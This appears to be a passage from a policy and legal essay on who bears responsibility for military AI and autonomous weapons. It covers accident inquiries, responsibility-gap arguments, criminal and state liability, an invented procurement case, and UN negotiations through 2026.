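Secrecy makes such comparisons difficult. The Board's full report is classified, and only a short summary is public. The F/A-18 investigation took more than 20 months to come out, according to a *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Even the published inquiries may leave out early choices. Ding says that military boards, usually staffed by operators who don't want to implicate senior procurement officials, tend to avoid questions about design. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times but never names RCA, the company that built Aegis. An essay for the Hoover Institution recommends following civil aviation, where investigators use logs to find out who was responsible for a faulty component or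 for a pilot's poor training.

Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes early choices look more decisive than they were. After an aircraft is lost, an old argument about a display can seem like the point where things went wrong, even if engineers had many similar arguments that had no serious consequences. Hawley himself saw hindsight bias in the Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 incident, which concluded that the officer had enough information to stop the engagement.

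Evidence from before an accident is the best protection against this. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published serious criticisms of Aegis's testing three weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, but it had done the interviews before the shooting, between September 1987 and March 1988. Hawley's 1992 paper and the poor IFF results in exercises also came before the accidents they relate to. This evidence shows that people could have foreseen some of the problems.

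Military cases don't show how likely an accident was, because researchers look up the warnings that came true and seldom count the others. An army could count them all by keeping every warning from its tests and exercises, recording which ones it acted on, and checking years later how many of the problems it left unaddressed had led to harm.

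## Can people be held responsible for choices made long before an attack?

The earlier choices that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns don't by themselves show who was to blame. Since the 2000s, some philosophers have argued that nobody would be to blame for what certain machines do. Supporters of the lifecycle view reply that people made decisions at every stage. Whether this reply works depends on the kind of responsibility in question, because the law treats a state very differently from a programmer.

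### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she has enough control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A manufacturer gives the operator this control by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. If the machine works as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

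Machines that learn during use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer's method was sound. The vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars, which the programmer could not have known about. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve blame. He thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society will have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

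*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the people killed in it, and considers who that could be. In his view, the programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. He also argues that programmers cannot be held responsible for choices the machine makes from its own experience, just as parents cannot be held responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

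Sparrow thinks that the more choices a weapon makes for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander who launched the aircraft. An artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't choose its target. We can't punish the machine either, unless it can suffer. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commanders' control but not mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

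Sparrow imagines an aircraft that acts for its own reasons, possibly including revenge for destroyed robots. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no new problem of responsibility, so his full argument applies only to much more independent machines. Matthias's argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only a machine that learns.

Matthias moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this mistake" to "nobody is responsible for it". He considers the reply that makers may know how often their machine fails, but rejects it because a statistic can't guarantee that there will be no errors. Makers can be responsible without such a guarantee. A man who speeds past a school can't predict which child will step into the road, but we still blame him for taking the risk. Someone who releases a machine with a known error rate, in a place where errors kill, is in much the same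 position. This leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, for mistakes of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

### Many decisions, many hands

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Conn and Bode would also look for responsibility among designers, testers and buyers. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on criminal law, draws on traceability, the idea that at least one person involved in designing or using a system must be in a position to understand its possible effects.

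If armed forces always met that condition, they would close most of Matthias's gap. But it is a proposal about how to organise the work, and many projects may not meet it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He thought officials should answer for their own contributions, judged by what they did and knew. He rejected both automatically blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively.

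In a weapons project with several hundred people, each person's share of the blame may be very small. Someone who labels pictures of lorries may not know that the pictures are for a weapon. An engineer may know, but also know that the company would replace her within a week if she refused. Both have a reasonable excuse, and so may everyone else, even though together they produced a weapon that kills the wrong people.

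This problem of scattered knowledge is older than AI and would also arise with a badly built bridge. An organisation can address it by giving somebody the job of collecting what the others know, and that person can't then plead ignorance if he never asked. But no reorganisation would let him predict everything a learning machine will do, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### The person nearest the machine

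When many people share responsibility for a system, blame often falls on whoever was operating it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

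In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, American safety investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped their investigation of the company. According to the chapter, people who only supervise a car probably cannot stay alert enough to regain control in time, which makes the job itself part of the problem.

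However, the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An operator who behaves badly deserves some blame, and Elish's term fits only when the blame is out of proportion to their control. Hindsight may have led the Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown to place such disproportionate blame on the officer who gave the order.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Conn and Bode use "responsibility" for the legal question of whether a state has broken international law or a person has committed a war crime. They use "accountability" to mean making officials or institutions answer for their actions and giving people some recourse when they fail. They add that many participants in the international debate use the two words interchangeably, perhaps because the distinction translates poorly into French, German and Mandarin.

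| Kind | Who bears it | What it requires | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | A person | They knew or should have known enough, and could have acted differently | Blame or an apology |
| Organisational accountability | An army, ministry or company | It had a task and must explain how it carried it out | Compensation, dismissals or new procedures |
| Individual criminal liability | A person | A prohibited act, usually with a causal link to the harm, and a guilty state of mind | Punishment |
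| State responsibility | A state | People acting for it breached one of its international obligations | An end to the breach, reparation and guarantees against repetition |

### Prosecuting a developer

Criminal liability is the hardest of the four to establish against someone who worked on a weapon years before an attack. The most likely charge would be the war crime of attacking civilians, and a prosecutor would have to prove conduct, causation and intent.

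Choices made long before an attack are difficult to fit into the legal definition of the criminal conduct. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prohibits "directing" an attack against civilians, and writing software or signing a purchase contract doesn't look much like directing an attack. Additional Protocol I defines the crime partly by the death or injury it causes, so a prosecutor would have to connect the developer's work to the victims.

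To decide whether someone caused a harm, courts commonly begin by asking whether it would have happened without that person's act. This test includes too many people, because the attack would not have happened without the firm that made the batteries either. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* therefore favours holding programmers responsible only for risks that they could foresee and that it was their job to prevent. A badly designed algorithm could be such a risk. The chapter excludes many others, such as another worker's labelling errors, a poorly designed screen or an unforeseeable change in enemy tactics. This is fair to programmers, but it may leave nobody responsible for a mistake that falls between two jobs.

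Intent is probably the biggest obstacle. A developer who deliberately builds a weapon to kill civilians clearly has it, but most developers would be trying to prevent such deaths. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets this as excluding recklessness, where someone foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk, and reports that the International Criminal Court confirmed this in *Katanga*. The chapter on programmers treats the question as still open for war crimes and notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks under Additional Protocol I. Carelessness isn't enough under either treaty, although it can be enough for a homicide conviction under national law, for example after a car accident.

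A procurement official is even further from the attack than a programmer, although a signed document may show which risks he knew about. Prosecutors could instead accuse him of assisting someone else's crime, but then someone else must have committed one. Commanders' liability for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes has the same limitation, because a machine can't commit a crime. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) points out that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) found significant obstacles to civil liability as well.

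Under the Rome Statute, conduct is a war crime only if it takes place in the context of an armed conflict and is associated with it. A programmer who finishes a weapon's target-recognition software in peacetime, three years before a war, may fall outside this definition. If she updates the software during the war, the connection is much easier to prove. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* suggests that a programmer's control can continue after she has finished the code, because her decisions take effect when the weapon operates. That seems reasonable for someone who still maintains the weapon, but is hard to justify for someone who left the company before the war began.

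### State responsibility before an attack

None of these obstacles excuses the state. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2023) argues that a state can break international law while it is still developing or buying a system. A state is responsible when conduct attributed to it breaches one of its obligations. In general, nobody has to prove that an official meant to do wrong or that anyone suffered harm.

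Boutin thinks an attack can be attributed to a state only through something a person did or failed to do. Other lawyers find attribution simpler, since whatever soldiers do on duty counts as the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin worries that an operator who merely watches a system may not be doing anything that causes the breach. She therefore looks to the people who decided to adopt and deploy the system. If an air defence system fires automatically, for example, the relevant conduct is the decision to activate it and set its limits. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

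Development and procurement are easier to attribute to a state, because a ministry that builds or buys a weapon is plainly acting for the state. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them, which Boutin reads as a duty to prevent violations in advance. Together with weapons reviews and human rights law, this means states must design systems to comply with the law and test the ones they buy. A state can't use the technology's complexity or the supplier's secrecy as an excuse. If a system can't be made to comply, the state must stop the project or give people a larger role in it. The state must also regulate private companies in its territory, and is responsible for its own failure to do so.

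This reading of the law is persuasive, but it is partly Boutin's own, and governments may accept a narrower one. Some, including the United States, have not joined Additional Protocol I and so have no treaty duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. Enforcement is a bigger weakness. A state is legally responsible even if nobody makes a claim, but other states will rarely learn about a negligent test in a secret programme. A finding against the state also doesn't identify the official who was negligent.

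### An invented case

Suppose a ministry is buying a weapon that flies over an area and attacks mobile missile launchers without further human approval. In trials, a tester finds that when the sun is low, the weapon mistakes 4% of the buses it sees for launchers. She reports this and recommends against using it near roads at dawn or dusk. The project is late, so the procurement official accepts the risk and leaves the warning out of the manual. Two years later a war begins. A commander who has read the manual launches the weapon at dawn, and it destroys a bus and kills 19 civilians.

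The official seems to bear most of the moral responsibility, because he knew about the danger, could easily have passed on the warning, and was required by his job to do so. The tester did what her role required, unless she knew that he had dropped the warning and had some way to tell the commander. The commander has a good excuse if she had no reason to doubt the manual. A minister who pressed for early delivery may deserve some blame too, depending on what he knew.

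The ministry should be accountable even if nobody can agree on how much to blame the official. It owes the families an explanation and compensation, and other commanders an immediate warning. It also has to find out why one person could remove a safety limit without anyone else noticing. It could dismiss the official for removing the limit without having to show that he had committed a crime.

A war crimes prosecution would probably fail. The commander thought she was attacking a missile launcher, and the tester had tried to prevent the mistake. The official's best defence is that he didn't intend to kill anyone. Under Article 30, a person also intends a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and a 4% risk is far below that standard. But if the army's weapons came across 100 buses at dawn, and each encounter carried an independent 4% risk, the chance of at least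 one mistake would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. An official who expected such heavy use could be almost sure that the weapon would eventually attack a bus, without knowing when or where. A court would probably not treat this as intent to attack the particular bus.

If the court accepted recklessness, the official would be more likely to be convicted. He could say that the commander's decision came between his own act and the deaths, but this argument is weak because he had withheld from her the fact that might have changed her mind. It would still help him that he signed the papers in peacetime, but he would lose this defence if he had also ignored a second report that reached him during the war.

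The state is in the weakest position. The official and the commander both acted for it, so it can't treat their conduct as a private matter. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the laws of war, but the state would struggle to call this mistake reasonable when its own ministry had the tester's report. On Boutin's argument, the state may have breached its duties two years earlier, when it bought the weapon and dropped the warning, and this would be true even if the war had never happened. The weapon might still be lawful, because commanders could have used it safely at midday.

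### Should earlier decision-makers answer for an attack?

Conn and Bode write that decision-makers at any stage "could and possibly should be held accountable" if their decisions made the outcome worse. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it would include an engineer whose careful decision, based on the best available evidence, turned out badly. A fairer rule would cover only people who neglected a risk that they could foresee and had the power and duty to deal with. In the invented case, this rule would cover the official but not the tester.

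Existing law covers part of what Conn and Bode want. States have duties during development, courts can punish people who deliberately build weapons for crimes, and employers can discipline negligent staff. Boutin prefers to work out how existing rules apply to AI before writing new ones. Conn and Bode think new or updated legal requirements may be necessary because the existing rules were written with conventional weapons in mind. Boutin's approach seems right for states, whose obligations are broad enough to cover early decisions. Conn and Bode are more convincing about individuals, because the official who hid the warning might escape any criminal penalty.

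Governments could fill some of this gap with fairly modest duties. They could require a named official to sign for each known risk and to tell whoever will launch the weapon about it. They could put similar duties on companies through contracts or national law. Some countries might need a new criminal offence to punish someone who recklessly conceals a danger. Crootof's "war torts" would instead make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons, without proof that any individual was at fault. Boutin says strict liability of this kind, which applies even to a state that took care, would require new international rules.

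Blaming a tester or an official doesn't by itself make a commander less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If two men push a third off a bridge, each is fully guilty. Some people might still worry that commanders would take less care if they could blame others, but better disclosure would often make commanders more accountable. If the commander in the invented case had received the warning and still launched the weapon at dawn, she would have lost her excuse. Sparrow's exception for manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limits works the same way.

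That exception can also be abused. A ministry could send a commander 400 pages of warnings and then blame her for missing the one about buses, making her a moral crumple zone. An official should therefore have to show that the warning was clear and reached her in time to act on it.

Wider liability could also discourage honest reporting. A tester who fears prosecution may record less, and in the invented case, nobody could have known about the buses without the tester's report. The law should therefore protect people who report problems, and punish hiding a known risk more severely than misjudging one.

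## How far have states accepted the lifecycle view?

Most states now accept in writing that people are responsible for military AI throughout a system's life. They have said so in principles, declarations and UN resolutions since 2019, but none of these texts creates a new binding duty. In November 2026 the parties to the main UN treaty on conventional weapons gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

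### What states have endorsed

The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, a year after touchpoints entered the talks, the parties endorsed a set of guiding principles, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Under one principle, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should consider this responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle. Under another, people and machines may interact in various forms and at various stages. That wording would cover both an officer who approves each strike and an engineer who set a limit years earlier.

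In 2023 the GGE added that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Governments were also starting to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that year, and the United States launched its own Political Declaration there. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports that 58 states supported the first summit's Call to Action and 63 supported the Blueprint for Action from the second summit, in Seoul. Spain hosted a third in February 2026.

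| Document | Support | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE guiding principles (2019) | All parties to the Convention | No | Responsibility over the whole life cycle; risk assessment in design, development, testing and deployment |
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | 58 states | No | Human responsibility for decisions made with AI |
| US Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states | No | Testing over a system's whole life; oversight of the riskiest systems by senior officials |
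| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | 63 states | No | Human involvement in development, deployment and use |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI (December 2024) | A large majority | No | International law at every stage, from before design to decommissioning |
| Third REAIM summit's declaration (2026) | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | Chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training |

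The General Assembly's list of stages is the most complete, but no state has to act on it. Support from the leading military powers has weakened. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents but not the third, while China endorsed only the first. None of the documents sets up a body to check what governments do.

The General Assembly has voted separately on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states backed a resolution arranging a meeting on the subject in New York, with 15 abstentions and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Calling for negotiations goes further than arranging a meeting, so the difference between the votes doesn't necessarily mean that any state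 changed its view.

### Advice from experts

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first REAIM summit. In September 2025 the commission recommended "responsibility by design", building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. Its advisers included Bode, Conn, Assaad, Dorsey and Hepworth, scholars who argue for the lifecycle view, so its support for that view isn't independent of theirs.

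GC REAIM set out three principles: military AI must comply with international law, organisations must design and test it systematically over its whole life, and the people involved need training and institutional support to make informed decisions. Its five main recommendations were to:

- base the development and use of military AI on ethics and international law;
- agree at a legally binding level that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons;
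- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's conception to its retirement;
- establish a permanent international dialogue that includes industry and civil society;
- create a network of experts to help states that have less expertise.

The commission asks for a binding commitment only in its nuclear recommendation, and even there it would accept national declarations. For the lifecycle, it relies on each state to decide where to intervene and to give companies incentives. It also holds that engineers must build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This principle fits the lifecycle view badly, because an operator with an "approve" button and 54 seconds for each target could have that responsibility on paper and easily become a moral crumple zone.

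The UN held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, including a two-part session on the life cycle. In the second part, Bode, speaking as an expert, warned of "nominal" human control, where people appear to perform important legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. She suggested, without binding states, that users compare an AI system's output with other intelligence and have a way to challenge it, which would also help them keep their skills. She thought measures in the GGE's draft seemed designed to prevent nominal control, although the draft didn't use the term.

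### The report of September 2026

The GGE met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible instrument. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, presented the result the following week at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a machine transcript of his speech.

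Before a weapon is used, the elements call for legal reviews and for measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. During use, the elements require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people should exercise both. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, which matter most after an attack has gone wrong.

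The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and the group rejected proposals to define it by its designers' purpose. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on the last day how the definition treats targets. A particular formation picked out by the officers planning an attack counts as a specific group of targets. If the officers give the weapon a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the definition can still cover the weapon. Wood's anti-tank weapon, sent out to attack any tank in an area, would probably be covered.

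Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but doesn't say which state asked for which deletion.

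The loss of traceability and predictability probably matters more than the loss of the words "design and development". Early decisions give people influence over an attack but not control if the weapon is unpredictable, and investigators can't link a mistake to an early decision without records. The requirement that people understand a weapon's anticipated effects replaces some of what was lost, but not traceability, because a commander can understand what a weapon will do without anyone recording who trained it or on what data.

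Campaigners had already worried about the status of the lifecycle measures in earlier drafts. A section of the rolling text introduced them as steps for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for the phrase to be removed so that the whole section could become law.

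Türkiye's delegate, by contrast, put on record before the report was adopted that every "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews doesn't bind it to the protocol's duty to conduct them. The delegate also said that the text doesn't require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

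### The Review Conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, start negotiations on rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating after the September session, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate for a binding protocol.

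The Convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision even if a majority supports it. Talks continued through the last night and ended shortly before five on Saturday morning. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, says that Russia led the opposition and used procedural delays from the first day. In the same report, diplomats described the American delegation as more cooperative, though the Americans also hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

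The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The GGE will work on it in 2027 and 2028. Anews reported that it will cover how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, how states should implement those laws, and other possible measures. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Adopting a protocol will still require consensus.

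Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, because the Convention's parties have moved from collecting elements to developing an instrument, but the states that oppose a binding one have given up very little.

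### Is existing law enough?

In September, Russia gave the clearest statement of the case against further restrictions on weapons with AI. It said that international law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for restricting them further. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it.

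This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. An attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used, and a national review can cover one weapon in far more detail than a treaty could. A treaty's definition of autonomy might also soon become outdated.

Austria replied to this kind of argument at the same meeting, saying that it wanted legal clarity and that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. If each state decides what human control means, two states can deploy the same weapon under incompatible rules and both claim to comply. Anews reported that Stop Killer Robots counted over 95 governments in favour of a treaty at the Review Conference.

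The ICRC has long argued that people need to judge the circumstances of an attack. It wants a treaty that keeps the GGE's elements and adds the ban it proposed in 2021 on autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026). The treaty would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a civilian bridge that has become a target only because an army is using it. These limits would prevent many mistakes even if nobody were watching the weapon. They might not save the families escaping a burning town in army lorries, because an army lorry is normally a military object. To protect them, the ICRC would have to rely on its other demand, that a person who can intervene supervises the weapon.

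### Agreement on words

In 2025 the GGE's chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the question and a disagreement between the United Kingdom and the United States over whether the law requires human control at all. Delegations later replaced the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

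The final wording doesn't seem to have settled the chair's question. Austria and Türkiye both joined the consensus, but Austria says that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, while Türkiye says that a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person approved beforehand. Governments can cite the text whether they want someone watching the road or think that setting a time limit before launch is enough. Lifecycle language has made it easier for states to agree on a text without agreeing on what soldiers must do to control a weapon during an attack.

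The lifecycle view has probably brought states closer on the earlier stages. Few governments object to testing a weapon, training its users or reviewing its legality, and many already do these things. But references to design and traceability were deleted in September, in the last days of a three-year process, so some states must have objected to them. Türkiye's concern about source code suggests one reason, which is that binding rules on development could expose military research and commercial secrets. Many states therefore accept the lifecycle view as a description of good practice but refuse to let others hold them to it.

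### National rules

States that think national procedures are sufficient can point to some fairly demanding ones. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although it exempts some types. It also requires realistic testing and training. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

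The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive applies to AI throughout defence, for the whole life of a system. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

The American Directive 3000.09 gives officials two definite occasions to stop a weapon, but it would generally not cover software that only recommends targets, because it is about weapons. JSP 936 does cover such software, so a British officer using the hypothetical vehicle-spotting tool would be under a rule written for AI. An American officer would have to look for such a rule outside the directive.

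Governments do much of the practical work when they buy systems. In March 2026, SIPRI briefed delegates on how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. The UNODA notice for the briefing describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. Faster procurement could leave less time for both.

Each of these rules binds only the forces of the government that wrote it, and that government can rewrite or waive it on its own. A treaty would make this harder, which is one of the main reasons some states want one and others don't.
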